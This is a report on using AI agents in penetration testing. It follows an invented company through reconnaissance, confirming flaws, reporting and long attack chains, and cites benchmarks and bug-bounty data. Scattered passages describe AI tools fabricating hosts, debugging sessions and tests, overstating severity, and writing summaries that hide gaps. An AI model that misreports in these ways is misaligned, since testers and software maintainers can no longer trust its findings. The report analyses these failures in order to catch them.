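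*Generative Artificial Intelligence-Supported Pentesting* (López Martínez, Cano and Ruiz-Martínez, 2025) compared the chat models Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Microsoft's Copilot across the stages of a test on GOAD, the simulated five-machine network. A simulated company has no public records, so for reconnaissance the researchers asked about Cano's employer. Claude 3 Opus found the most about the company, including its tax number and an internet address, but left out the person they had asked about by name. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a short profile of him. Copilot gave basic facts and refused the follow-up questions. The researchers noted that anyone could have found all this with a search engine, and that the models mainly saved time.

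The models also differed in how well they read scan results. Claude 3 Opus reduced very long output to a useful summary of users, groups and password rules. GPT-4 Turbo left out the users and told the researchers to run a script that didn't exist. Copilot accepted only 40,000 characters at a time, too few for some scans. After the break-in, all three were less useful. Windows' built-in antivirus blocked most of the commands Claude suggested, and the researchers failed to raise their privileges on their chosen target.

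Agents now run the scans themselves, and leading models accept far more than 40,000 characters. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* compares the recent leap in models' security skills to the earlier one in software engineering. But in June 2026, respondents to the Pentest-Tools.com survey were still complaining that AI tools cited nonexistent entries in the public catalogue of known flaws.

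### From 620 entries to a short list

All the numbers in this example are invented. Tarnholt's tester has four lists of website names and internet addresses, with 620 entries in total. From experience, she expects sorting them by hand to take 14 hours: three to merge the lists, five to find out who owns what, four to read scan results and two to decide where to start. This time she gives the sorting to an agent and checks its work.

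| Step | Entries left | What the tester does | Her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the four lists | 620 | Writes the instructions and sets up the tools | 60 min |
| Merge duplicates | 380 | Checks 15 of the merged entries | 15 min |
| Remove names that no longer lead to an address | 210 | Has a script repeat all 170 lookups | 10 min |
| Set aside other companies' systems | 60 | Compares all 60 with the signed address list, and checks a random 30 of the 150 set aside | 90 min |
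| Scan, and remove machines that don't respond | 36 | Repeats the scan of the 24 silent machines in the afternoon | 10 min |
| Rank the rest | 9 | Confirms the software on the nine by hand, and skims the other 27 | 145 min |

This takes her five and a half hours. The agent must not scan anything until the tester has confirmed that it is in scope. The agent can safely look up names before then, because a lookup only queries the internet's directory of addresses.

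The model made two mistakes in her sample of 30. Both involve servers that Tarnholt rents from a cloud provider, which the model assigned to the provider. So she checks the other 45 cloud addresses that the model set aside, which takes another hour and a half, and finds three more mistakes. None of the five servers is on the signed list, so she sends them to the IT manager and doesn't scan them. She has now spent seven hours, half of what she would have spent without AI.

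She was lucky that the model had made the same mistake several times, because sampling is much better at finding repeated mistakes than a single one. If the model had wrongly set aside ten of the 150 systems, a random sample of 30 would have included at least one of them about 90% of the time. If it had wrongly set aside only one, the sample would have missed it 80% of the time.

That is why she skims all 27 machines that didn't make the short list. One of them runs a homemade program that drivers use to confirm deliveries, which the model has labelled "unknown, low priority". She adds it, bringing the short list to ten machines. The supplier portal is at the top.

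If she had accepted the agent's output unchecked, she would have spent one hour instead of seven, but she would have missed the five rented servers and the drivers' program. The agent's summary gave no indication that anything was missing.

### How reconnaissance goes wrong

A model sometimes lists hosts that have never existed. If Tarnholt has servers called "mail1" and "mail2", the model may add "mail3" because it fits the pattern. Such errors are easy to catch if every entry must include the date and the tool or page it came from, because an invented host has no source. Looking up an invented host also usually returns nothing.

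Outdated hosts are more dangerous because they do have a source. An archive from 2022 may list an address that Tarnholt used then but that now belongs to a dentist. The address responds to a scan, which can look like confirmation. The warning signs are an old date and a website or certificate that has nothing to do with kitchen fittings.

Many services announce a version number when something connects to them, and a model can compare it with public lists of flaws. But some suppliers repair a flaw without changing the main version number, so a repaired server still looks vulnerable. A model can also miss a vulnerable service that runs on an unusual port. *Automation-Exploit* (2026) describes how passive methods misidentify such services, and its system sends a web request to the port to see what responds. If a model's only evidence is a port number or a single announced version, the tester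 should treat its conclusion as a guess. When two tools disagree about a version, the scaffold should keep both answers, because a summary that includes only one hides the disagreement.

The most serious error is mistaking someone else's system for the client's. *TagZilla* (2026) points out that one internet address can have several plausible owners: the regional registry that manages the block, the hosting company that leases part of it, and the customer that uses it. A model asked who owns an address may name any of them. The tester needs to know who uses the address and who must authorise a test, and these may be different companies.

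Specialists also find it hard to match addresses to organisations. *Risky Business* (2019) describes how BitSight, a company that measures organisations' security from the outside, developed its method over four years. BitSight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses, but it still searched registries manually as part of the process and had problems with shared addresses and cloud services.

Several unrelated websites at one address, or a registration that names only a hosting company, should make the tester suspect that the target shares the address with others. A wrong guess here can be harmful, because scanning an unrelated site, such as a dentist's, is overreach (testing something outside the scope) and possibly a crime. The allow-list should therefore come from the signed permission, and the agent must not be able to add its own discoveries to it.

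A model can also neglect unusual systems, as it did with the drivers' program. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the models scored 0.55 and 0.61 at gathering weaknesses on two of the systems, where at least 86% of the weaknesses had a number in the public catalogue of known flaws. They averaged below 0.10 on three others, where most of the weaknesses had no number. Yang and colleagues explain that catalogued flaws are easy to collect because the entries follow a fixed format. Homemade programs and careless settings aren't in any catalogue.

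If every machine on the model's short list runs a well-known product with a published flaw, the model has probably favoured software it recognises. The tester can ask for a separate list of everything the model couldn't identify and check it herself. Experienced testers tend to like that list because a program that nobody outside the company has seen may never have had a security test.

Finally, an agent may never stop collecting information. Reconnaissance has no signal that it is finished, like the flag in a puzzle, and each scan turns up another name to look into. This problem is fairly clear in the log, where the agent scans the same machines repeatedly and the inventory grows while the short list stays the same. If Tarnholt's agent is still collecting on Wednesday, it has used up half the week.

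A time limit is the simplest remedy. The tester can also have the agent stop when an hour of collecting hasn't changed the short list, then name the first machine to test and explain why. She can resume reconnaissance later if the attack gives her access to a new part of the network. At Tarnholt she stops the agent at four o'clock on Monday, with eleven names still unexplained, and starts on the portal.

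## Confirming weaknesses and writing the report

By late Monday afternoon, Tarnholt's tester has only a version number to suggest that the supplier portal is vulnerable. The agent has matched the software to a published flaw that lets a visitor run commands on the server without a password. Version numbers can be misleading, so she has to find out whether the weakness exists and how much it matters, then give the IT manager enough evidence to check it himself.

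### From suspicion to finding

The tester first writes the suspicion as a hypothesis that a test could prove wrong, such as "A visitor without an account can make the portal server run a command." This wording also makes it clear what to test, whereas "The portal looks vulnerable" is too vague.

Next she needs the least harmful test that would come out differently if the hypothesis were false. Deleting a file would test the hypothesis but might break the portal. Having the server return its own internal name would also test it, since an outsider wouldn't know the name, and would change nothing. The agent proposes this test and, as the permission sheet requires, waits for her approval. She adds a control, an almost identical request without the part that should trigger the flaw. If the name comes back both times, the test has proved nothing, because the portal probably prints the name on every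 page.

The scaffold saves both requests, the raw responses and the times. The agent's own account of the test doesn't count as evidence, because a language model can describe a test that never took place. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyzes an example involving curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, whose development Daniel Stenberg leads. The AI blamed a function that doesn't exist in curl, invented a debugging session and described a crash that doesn't happen.

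Something other than the model that made the claim then has to reproduce the result. The simplest option is a short script, with no language model in it, that repeats the saved request and looks for the server's name. XBOW, which sells an autonomous AI tester and created the test set of the same name, calls such checks "validators" in *The Road to Top 1*. When its system reports a flaw that would run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser, an automated browser opens the page and checks whether the code ran. Some of XBOW's validators use a language model instead, which is weaker because two models can share a misunderstanding. A colleague who follows the tester's written steps is slower than a script but will also notice a missing step.

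The severity of a weakness depends on what an attacker needs beforehand, what they gain from the attack and what the organisation uses the system for. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) describes how curl's security team works out with the reporter what triggers a flaw and what it can lead to, then chooses one of four severity levels. The team also drafts a repair, partly to make sure that it has understood the problem. Tarnholt's tester can use the portal's repair to check her understanding too. Her script should fail once the IT manager has updated the portal, and if it still works, one of them has misunderstood the flaw.

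Finally, she removes whatever the tests left behind. The name test leaves nothing, but later ones may leave uploaded files, test accounts or running programs. She works from the log rather than relying on the agent's memory, and the IT manager confirms that everything is gone.

If the only way to test for a weakness might crash the warehouse system, she should list the weakness as suspected and explain why she didn't test it.

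### The false-alarm arithmetic

Suppose an agent examines 200 spots where Tarnholt might have a weakness, and 10 of them are truly weak. The agent catches 90% of the weak spots and wrongly flags 5% of the others. That sounds like a good tool. It produces 9 true reports, but 5% of 190 is 9.5, so it also produces 9.5 false ones, and only about 49% of its reports are right. In general, if $w$ is the share of spots that are weak, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of correct reports is

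$$\frac{wd}{wd + (1-w)f}$$

An independent check that removes nine in ten false reports leaves 9 true and 0.95 false, so about 90% are right. This is why the reproduction step is worth so much. The result also depends heavily on the target:

| Target | True reports | False reports | Share right | Share right after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 spots, 10 weak | 9 | 9.5 | 49% | 90% |
| 400 spots, 10 weak | 9 | 19.5 | 32% | 82% |
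| 200 spots, 2 weak | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% | 65% |

The agent is equally skilled in all three rows, but a larger network with the same number of weaknesses gives it more chances to be wrong. Its reports therefore become less reliable as the number of machines and routes grows. A company that maintains its network well will also get a worse ratio of true to false reports than one that neglects it.

The check also has to be independent. Suppose half of the false reports come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. The checker then removes none of these and nine in ten of the other half, which leaves 5.2 false reports, and the share of correct reports in the first example drops from 90% to 63%.

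Checking the weaknesses an agent reports does not reveal the ones it missed. If a target has ten weaknesses and the agent has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it will find all ten only about 35% of the time.

Checking findings also costs far more than scanning. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, or about $72 an hour, not including repairs.

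### What happened to AI reports on HackerOne and at curl

In a bug-bounty programme, an organisation invites outsiders to report weaknesses and usually pays for valid reports. The platform HackerOne hosts many of these programmes. These programmes provide useful evidence because the software's owner judges each report.

In mid-2025, XBOW's system reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking with nearly 1,060 submissions, all from black-box testing. XBOW's own figures contradict its statement that programme owners confirmed every submission. It lists outcomes for 886 reports, with another 158 new or awaiting review. Of the 886, owners had resolved or accepted 433 (49%), 208 (23%) were duplicates of earlier reports, and 245 (28%) were marked "informative" or "not applicable". Duplicates usually describe real weaknesses, and some of the "informative" reports concerned types of flaw that a programme's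 rules excluded, so probably around three quarters of the 886 reports described real weaknesses.

That is a good result for 2025, but XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. The post doesn't include the number they rejected. One programme also expelled XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners.

curl had a much worse year. By early July 2025, about 20% of its submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. The Linux news site LWN recounts what he tried. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026 he closed the bounty, although he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, as Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*,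 notes. When curl returned to HackerOne in March, it no longer paid rewards, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

Then the reports improved. In April, Stenberg (2026, *High-Quality Chaos*) wrote that 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly above the level before the flood, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. The end of the rewards may have helped, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, so better models are probably the main reason. By October, made-up reports had practically vanished, and all of the several hundred recent submissions involved AI (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). The reports often came with working demonstrations, which used to be difficult for reporters to produce.

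The maintainers of curl now have too many accurate reports. They received about ten a day in one October week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Two days after that message, the project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders could help.

The difficulty now lies in telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, as a batch of reports from November shows. OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers found real problems behind 41 of the reports (91%) but accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. The other 36 problems were "just bugs", ordinary errors that an attacker can't realistically use. Tarnholt's tester needs findings that are real and that matter, so the 11% is the relevant figure for her.

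Other AI-assisted searches of curl in 2026 had similar results. In a project with OpenAI, the security firm Trail of Bits assigned an engineer to the code for a week. This work produced 22 issues, and a week later the maintainers were treating one as a vulnerability (count from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*). The security company AISLE sent 29 reports in August, and six flaws entered the public catalogue, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

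| Search of curl's code in 2026 | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos, spring | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Together that makes 13 out of 101. But curl is among the most closely examined programs in the world, so the false-alarm arithmetic implies a low share of correct reports. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. An agent should do considerably better on a portal that is two years out of date.

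The bug bounty platform HackerOne now offers its customers AI agents that validate incoming reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

### What access to source code changes

All four searches of curl had access to its public source code, an advantage XBOW's system lacked on HackerOne. Without source code, an agent can only send requests and study the responses. Access to the code also lets it read parts of the program that rarely run and trace a user's input to the place where it does damage. The agent can then build a private copy and crash it repeatedly without affecting other users.

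A flaw in the code may not be a weakness in the running system, because the owner may have switched off the affected feature. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI tools combine options in sequences that no real application is likely to use. A tester who finds a flaw in source code therefore still has to show that an attacker can reach it on the live system.

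The largest published example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let companies and open-source projects search their software with its model Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source code, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% valid.

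Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic had released too few details and that almost nobody had patched anything. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger. It listed only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings made by then. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Because withdrawals outnumber repairs, Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim of a 91.4% true-positive rate (the share of findings that prove to be real). His doubt seems premature, since 2,096 others were still with the maintainers, but he also found that Anthropic's dashboard claimed 421 repaired findings, about twice the ledger's count. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can disclose findings. AI has made the search so fast that most of the results are waiting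 for someone to confirm them.

In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing, security engineers review the AI's findings before any maintainer sees them. In the first week, the engineers and models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

The same programme led to the most serious discovery of the year. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server without a password. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an OpenAI-funded source-code audit. Google's security company Wiz independently found both some weeks later with GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool.

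Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs remained in the code because nobody could exploit them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that the AI-assisted researchers turned a two-year-old bug into working attacks in two weeks. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that exploitation required "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

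This is strong evidence against the idea that AI helps only with simple weaknesses. But the chain ran inside one program, whose code the researchers could read and run as often as they liked. A tester can do neither with most of the forty machines on Tarnholt's network. Calif used ordinary public models with no special tools, and it credits its own knowledge of PHP's history more than the model.

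For Tarnholt, the obvious candidate is the drivers' homemade program, since Tarnholt owns the code. The tester should ask for the code on Monday, because the managing director has to agree before it goes to the model's developer.

### Flaws in the business logic

The portal's other flaw lets suppliers approve changes to their own bank details, and no update will repair it. Testers call this a business-logic flaw, meaning one that depends on what the business intends.

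Such flaws are hard to find because the server doesn't crash, return an error or reveal its internal name. Both requests come from a supplier with a valid account and get a normal response. The source code helps only a little, because a model reading it can detect that the program never checks whether the same person made and approved a change, but not whether the program should forbid this. A supplier with one employee might have no other way to update its details.

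The curl reports are the closest evidence here, because the maintainers had to decide in each case how curl was meant to behave. In one of the 45 reports from OSS Scanner, the AI proposed replacing curl's correct behaviour with an inferior one that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. In his October slides, Stenberg calls AI "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context".

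In the same slides, Stenberg describes some success on this problem. He credits the AI tools with knowing the protocols that curl uses and taking the programmers' comments into account. So a model can detect when code contradicts an intention that somebody has written down. This doesn't measure how well AI finds flaws in a company's approval rules, which may not be written down, but it suggests that a tester should get those rules in writing before the agent starts.

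On Tuesday, Tarnholt's tester meets the head of accounts for an hour. The agent has used the portal's menus and manual to draft a grid of four roles and twelve actions, and the head of accounts marks which of the 48 combinations the company allows. The tester then asks which pairs of actions should require two different people. Twelve actions make 66 pairs, too many to discuss one by one, but the head of accounts immediately names three, including changing and approving bank details.

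The agent now logs in with test accounts and tries everything those accounts should not be able to do. It finds that suppliers can approve their own changes and that warehouse staff can see purchase prices. One of these findings alarms the head of accounts, who says the company chose to allow the other last year. The agent has done the tedious part, and a script can repeat each test. But this method can't catch violations of rules that nobody thought to mention. To find those violations, the tester has to keep asking naive questions about how the business makes and loses money.

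### Drafting the report

Reporting is the most common use of AI among the testing firms that CREST surveyed. By the time testers write the report, the evidence is already in the log, and much of the writing is putting it into a standard form. A model can also turn the technical version into a one-page summary for the managing director. If a finding takes an hour to write from scratch and twenty minutes to correct from a draft, twelve findings take four hours instead of twelve.

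The most common error in AI drafts is probably overstated impact. Among the findings in the Glasswing ledger whose ratings Garrity could compare, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In Anthropic's May figures, reviewers examined findings that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed such a rating for 62.4% of them. People also exaggerate, and LWN reports that bounty hunters label everything critical in the hope of a large reward. Stenberg considers it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

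A testing firm has a milder version of this incentive, since a report full of high-severity findings looks like good value. But the tester can't just lower every rating by one level, because three minor weaknesses may together give an attacker access to the payroll. She has to set the severity herself, based on the evidence and what she knows about Tarnholt.

The log shows that a visitor without a password can run commands on the portal server, using an account with few rights. It doesn't support the broader claim a model might write, that an attacker could take complete control of Tarnholt's network. If the tester later gets from the portal server to the file server, the report should describe that route as a separate finding with its own evidence. Otherwise the IT manager can't tell which repair would block the route.

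Missing evidence is harder to spot, because a paragraph can read well without it. The simplest defence is to require every factual sentence in the draft to cite a log entry, and have a script reject any that don't. The tester still has to read the cited entries, since a model can cite a real entry that doesn't support the claim.

AI drafts are also too long. Stenberg complains of repetitive reports that run to hundreds of lines, and he would like a person to write a short first paragraph explaining the problem. Tarnholt's tester should write those paragraphs herself, which would also show whether she understands each finding.

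Suggested fixes also need testing. Some of OSS Scanner's proposed patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to write the fix themselves.

### What the report must say about everything else

A buyer will tend to read silence about a system as good news. The report therefore needs a list of what the tester didn't examine, or examined only in part, with the reasons. In Tarnholt's case, it might include these entries:

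| System | What happened | What the report should say |
|---|---|---|
| Five rented cloud servers | They weren't on the signed list | Not tested; Tarnholt should find out who must authorise a test |
| Eleven unexplained names | The tester stopped reconnaissance on Monday afternoon | Not identified; they may belong to Tarnholt |
| Warehouse system | The tester avoided delivery hours | Tested only when few people were using it |
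| Drivers' program | The model refused one line of attack, and nobody had time to try it by hand | Partly tested, with the missing part named |
| Web shop | The agent worked for six hours and found nothing | No weakness found, with the model, date, hours and manual checks |

The web-shop entry is the easiest to get wrong, because a model summarising six hours of testing that found nothing may write that the shop is secure. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had run out of things to report in curl, but AISLE's 29 reports arrived within a day or so. The catalogue entries are real, although AISLE has a product to sell.

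Running an AI tool for longer doesn't guarantee that it will find a flaw either. PentesterLab (2026) describes how Eddie Zhang tried several AI-assisted approaches on a then-unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An autonomous agent called Strix ran for almost 12 hours without finding it.

The report should also include weaknesses that the tester confirmed but couldn't exploit. In 2024, it was reasonable to say that nobody could exploit the bugs in PHP, but two years later that was wrong. A statement like "We could not exploit this in four hours in November 2026, using this model" will still be true when better models are available, and Tarnholt can use it to see which results to check again.

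## Why AI agents fail on long attack chains and what helps

Confirming the flaw in Tarnholt's portal took one request and a control, but getting from the portal server to the payroll takes many more steps. An agent has to gain administrator rights on that server, find the stored password, work out which of forty machines accepts it, then repeat much of this from the next machine. An agent that is good at each of these tasks may still never reach the payroll.

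### The odds of completing a long chain

An agent has a 19% chance of completing a 32-step chain if the steps are independent, it has a 95% chance of success at each, and it gets only one try. Small changes to these assumptions can change that figure substantially.

| Agent | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% per step, one try | 19% |
| 99% per step, one try | 72% |
| 95% per step, one retry after each failure | 92% |
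| 95% per step, one retry, but the agent notices only half its failures | 43% |
| 95% per step, unlimited retries, but two in five failures are permanent | 52% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% nearly quadruples its chance of completing a 32-step attack, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Letting the 95% agent retry each failed step once helps even more. Both attempts at a step fail only 0.25% of the time, so the agent completes the whole attack with probability $0.9975^{32}$, or about 92%.

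Retrying only helps, though, if the agent notices that something went wrong and the new attempt has a real chance of working. If the agent has the wrong password, its tenth login will fail like its first.

Real steps also affect one another. If the agent records the warehouse password under the wrong server, every later login fails for the same reason. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incalmo* that an agent that fails to break into one machine also never discovers the weaknesses behind it. But an administrator's password found early can make ten later steps trivial, and a network often has more than one route to the payroll. The formula's estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

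### From separate stages to a whole attack

The PentestEval benchmark scores each stage of a penetration test separately. Yang and colleagues also joined the stages into a simple pipeline, in which GPT-4o attempted each stage in turn and passed its output to the next. They ran the pipeline three times on each of their 12 web systems.

In the separate tests, GPT-4o scored 0.39 for gathering weaknesses, 0.65 for filtering them, 0.27 for choosing the next attack and 0.27 for writing working attack code. The pipeline completed the attack in 31% of its runs. Most of the scores measure agreement with experts, not the probability of success, so their product, which is below 2%, doesn't predict how often the pipeline succeeds. An attacker can miss most of the weaknesses on the experts' list and still get in through one that it found.

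Even so, 31% is low, and Yang and colleagues looked for the cause by giving the pipeline the experts' answers for one stage at a time:

| What the pipeline received from the experts | Runs completed, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 (31%) |
| The list of possible weaknesses | 18 (50%) |
| The filtered list | 19 (53%) |
| The choice of what to attack next | 24 (67%) |

A better list of weaknesses helped a lot, and so did a better choice among them. GPT-4o tended to rate each weakness separately by what an attacker could gain from it, without accounting for what had to come first. On one system, an attacker needed to get in before running commands. The experts accounted for this dependency, but GPT-4o didn't. Even when the experts made the choice, GPT-4o still failed a third of the time, so writing and repairing the attack code was also a problem.

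Without human help, more elaborate systems did no better on the same targets. The original PentestGPT completed 39% of its runs when human experts carried out its suggestions and 31% when an agent did. Of the autonomous systems, VulnBot completed two of 36 runs and PentestAgent completed one, while Nuclei, a template-based scanner with no language model, completed four. All the AI systems used GPT-4o, which was already old when Yang and colleagues published, so 31% isn't a reliable estimate of current agents' success rate.

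### Two hundred failed runs

The most detailed account of why agents fail is a February 2026 study by Deng and colleagues. They identified 28 systems, of which ten met their criteria, and tested five on the XBOW puzzles, GOAD, and the 13 practice machines from the original PentestGPT experiment. They ran each system with four models and counted the best of three attempts. The ranges below cover all five systems.

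| Target | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW: tasks completed | 27–39% | 40–49% |
| Practice machines fully compromised, of 13 | 4–6 | 4–8 |
| GOAD machines compromised, of 5 | 0–1 | 1–2 |

Cochise, a system built specifically for that kind of Windows network, got the top GOAD scores. The four general systems compromised no GOAD machines with GPT-4o and one each with GPT-5.

Deng and colleagues then had two researchers independently classify what went wrong in 200 failed runs, 40 from each system. In 42% of the runs they found a capability gap: the agent had the right idea but couldn't carry it out, for example because it lacked a tool or got a command's syntax wrong. In the other 58%, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but failed at planning or at keeping track of its work.

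The types of failure varied with the length of the attack chain. On XBOW, where tasks take one to three steps, 68% of the failures were capability gaps. On GOAD, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps, 79% were planning and memory failures. GOAD also has more machines than an XBOW task and a different kind of software, so chain length may not be the only cause of the difference.

The label "capability gap" overstates what better tools can fix. Deng and colleagues use it for failures that they say better tools resolve, and they tested this by giving PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked. Its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, so the documentation fixed about 15% of the tasks PentestGPT had failed, far short of 68%. One reason is that documentation is only part of good tooling. Another is probably that an agent that gets a command right can still go wrong at the next step.

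Planning and memory failures took four forms, all of which could happen at Tarnholt.

Context forgetting accounted for 18% of the 200 runs. For example, an agent might find the password for the warehouse system on Tuesday, but start guessing passwords by Thursday because the scaffold has shortened the record twice and dropped the correct one.

In 16% of runs, the agent committed to one route too early. For example, it might spend all night on the file server's login page without checking the backup server, which still has the manufacturer's default password.

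The opposite mistake made up 12%. Here the agent scans all forty machines, scans them again in more detail, then looks up every program it has found. Each search turns up something new, so the agent never starts an attack. Deng and colleagues call this an imbalance between exploration and exploitation.

The remaining 12% were chain failures, in which the agent completes the separate steps but doesn't connect them. For example, it becomes administrator on the portal server and finds a route to the warehouse system that only an administrator can use. Then it tries the route from the ordinary account, fails, and marks the route as closed.

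Deng and colleagues attribute all four failures to agents' inability to tell how difficult a route is while they are on it. A human tester who has tried five things without success senses that it's time to move on. Their explanation fits the second and third failures well but is less convincing for forgetting, since a summary can omit a password however well the agent judges difficulty.

### Forgetting, or failing to commit

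Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, also blame lost information, drawing on a much larger body of work. Their review of 111 studies, described in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026), found that agents often lose track of credentials, sessions, routes and even authorisation when an attack moves from one stage to the next. Agents also relied on outdated facts, attached facts to the wrong machine, and took plausible output as proof that an action had worked. The reviewers attribute most failures of lateral movement to an outdated picture of the network.

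The review cites the 31% from PentestEval to show that success at single stages doesn't carry over to whole attacks, so despite its size, the review isn't independent evidence on this point. But the pattern recurs elsewhere. The agents in *From Capabilities to Performance*, which used older models, repeated commands they had already completed. They also failed every task that involved intercepting live traffic, partly because the network changed faster than they could respond.

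Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested the forgetting explanation in *Big Enough to Break Out* (September 2026) and came to doubt it. They compared two generations of PentestGPT on three public practice machines. The older system ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and a person typed in its commands without ever correcting them. The newer one used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked alone.

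The newer system solved all three machines in all nine of its standard runs. The older one solved the easiest machine in all five runs but stalled in all three runs on the others, after completing seven to nine of 14 subtasks. The two systems differ in almost everything, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the scaffold caused the improvement. The machines also have published solutions, which may have been in either model's training data.

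The stalled runs are more informative. In each, the agent had useful evidence but didn't turn it into a plan. In one run, a file's name was itself a password, but the agent mistook the decoy text inside the file for the password and spent about ten rounds guessing logins. In another, the agent controlled an ordinary account and spent six rounds on variations of one idea for becoming administrator, although its record contained clues to a better route. The third agent did forget an analysis it had finished and repeated it, but it recovered and found the address it needed. It then got stuck because it mistook a web address for a location in memory.

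Because three stalls by an older system are thin evidence, Lovelace and colleagues ran the newer system three times on Enigma, a practice machine that requires a longer chain, this time with Claude Opus 5. All three runs used up their 60 decisions without gaining a foothold. The agent spent almost all of each run listing and testing services, and in two runs it never tried to exploit anything. It kept dividing the same two services into smaller pieces but never gave itself the same task twice, which suggests that it wasn't forgetting its earlier work.

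This looks like the imbalance Deng and colleagues describe, in a much newer model, but it doesn't rule out forgetting. The scaffold stored everything in a database but showed the planning model only a small selection at each decision, including six recent observations and the last four completed tasks. An early clue could therefore have dropped out of the selection by the time a later one made it useful. The agent would then miss the connection without repeating a scan, so a count of repeated tasks wouldn't reveal the forgetting.

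### Estimating when to give up

PentestGPT v2, which Deng and colleagues built to address the failures they had found, gives the agent a substitute for the human tester's feeling that it's time to move on. It computes a difficulty score for each route from four inputs:

$$D = 0.3H + 0.3(1-E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1-S)$$

$H$ is the model's estimate of the remaining steps, rescaled so the shortest active route gets 0 and the longest gets 1. $E$ is the strength of the evidence along the route, where a working password counts as 1.0 and confirmation that a machine exists counts as 0.3. $C$ is the share of the context already in use, and $S$ is the success rate of earlier attempts on the route, adjusted so one or two failures don't reduce it to zero.

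Below 0.3, the agent attacks. Above 0.6, it gathers more information, and in between the model decides. If a route stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops it, but reconsiders if it later finds a password that might help. With invented values for two routes from Tarnholt's portal server, the score works like this:

| Route | $H$ | $E$ | $C$ | $S$ | $D$ | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
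| Try the stored password on the warehouse system | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.22 | Attack |
| Keep guessing the file server's password | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.68 | Gather information |

In a pilot study, the model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by an average of 4.2, a large error on a chain of five to ten. It was better at ranking routes by length, with a correlation of 0.71, so the formula uses only relative lengths. The scaffold also starts compressing the context when it is 40% full, because in a test of older models the share of instructions followed correctly fell from 94% to 78% at 60% full and to 61% at 80%. Those models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so newer ones may need a different limit.

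The scaffold keeps all routes in a tree outside the model. To pick the next one, it adds two numbers and subtracts a third:

$$\text{promise} + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}} - 0.5D$$

Promise is a running estimate, between 0 and 1, of whether the route will work. $N$ is the total number of actions so far, and $n$ is the number taken on this route. After 100 actions, the middle term adds a bonus of 0.43 to a route with 50 actions and 2.15 to a route with two. Neglected routes therefore eventually get tried, even if they look unpromising.

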